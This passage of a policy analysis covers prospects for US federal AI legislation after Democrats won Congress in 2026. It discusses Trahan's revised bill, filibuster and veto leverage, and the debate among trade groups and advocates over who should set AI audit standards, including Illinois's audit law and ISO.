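Democrats won control of both chambers in November and from January will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Politico reported that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

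H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill. The associations will have fewer allies in the majority, but they keep some leverage because a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and President Trump can veto the bill if it passes. In March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bill that leaves stricter state laws in place would give Republicans little of what they have sought, so they could demand broader preemption in return for their votes.

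At the December conference, Alan Butler of EPIC did not think a bill would become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote the failed bill, was not confident that one would. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Illinois developers would be unwise to wait for Congress before looking for an auditor.

### Who should write the standards?

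Schruers also said on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures and which standards it applies. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to create objective ways to document compliance. A legislature could act on this advice more easily than on CCIA's complaint in June that no credible system for these audits existed.

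Illinois has already defined what its auditors check, which is mostly whether a developer follows its own framework. ISO could help with the missing audit method, though perhaps not before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. But how much pandemic risk the public should accept is a political decision, and a standards body that includes developers is badly placed to make it.

On 16 September, 20 advocacy groups and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by government instead of by AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, which is also true of the White House accord.

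The advocates and the trade associations therefore agree that state laws lack an outside safety standard, but the associations use this as a reason to delay audits, while the advocates use it as a reason to give officials more power. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the advocates' position, although its verifiers would do much of the detailed work. The letter does not explain how the government would find enough experts to write the standards or how auditors would qualify. Public Citizen, which signed the letter, raised a similar problem with the June draft. Its policy counsel, J.B. Branch, said that without federal staff to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper".
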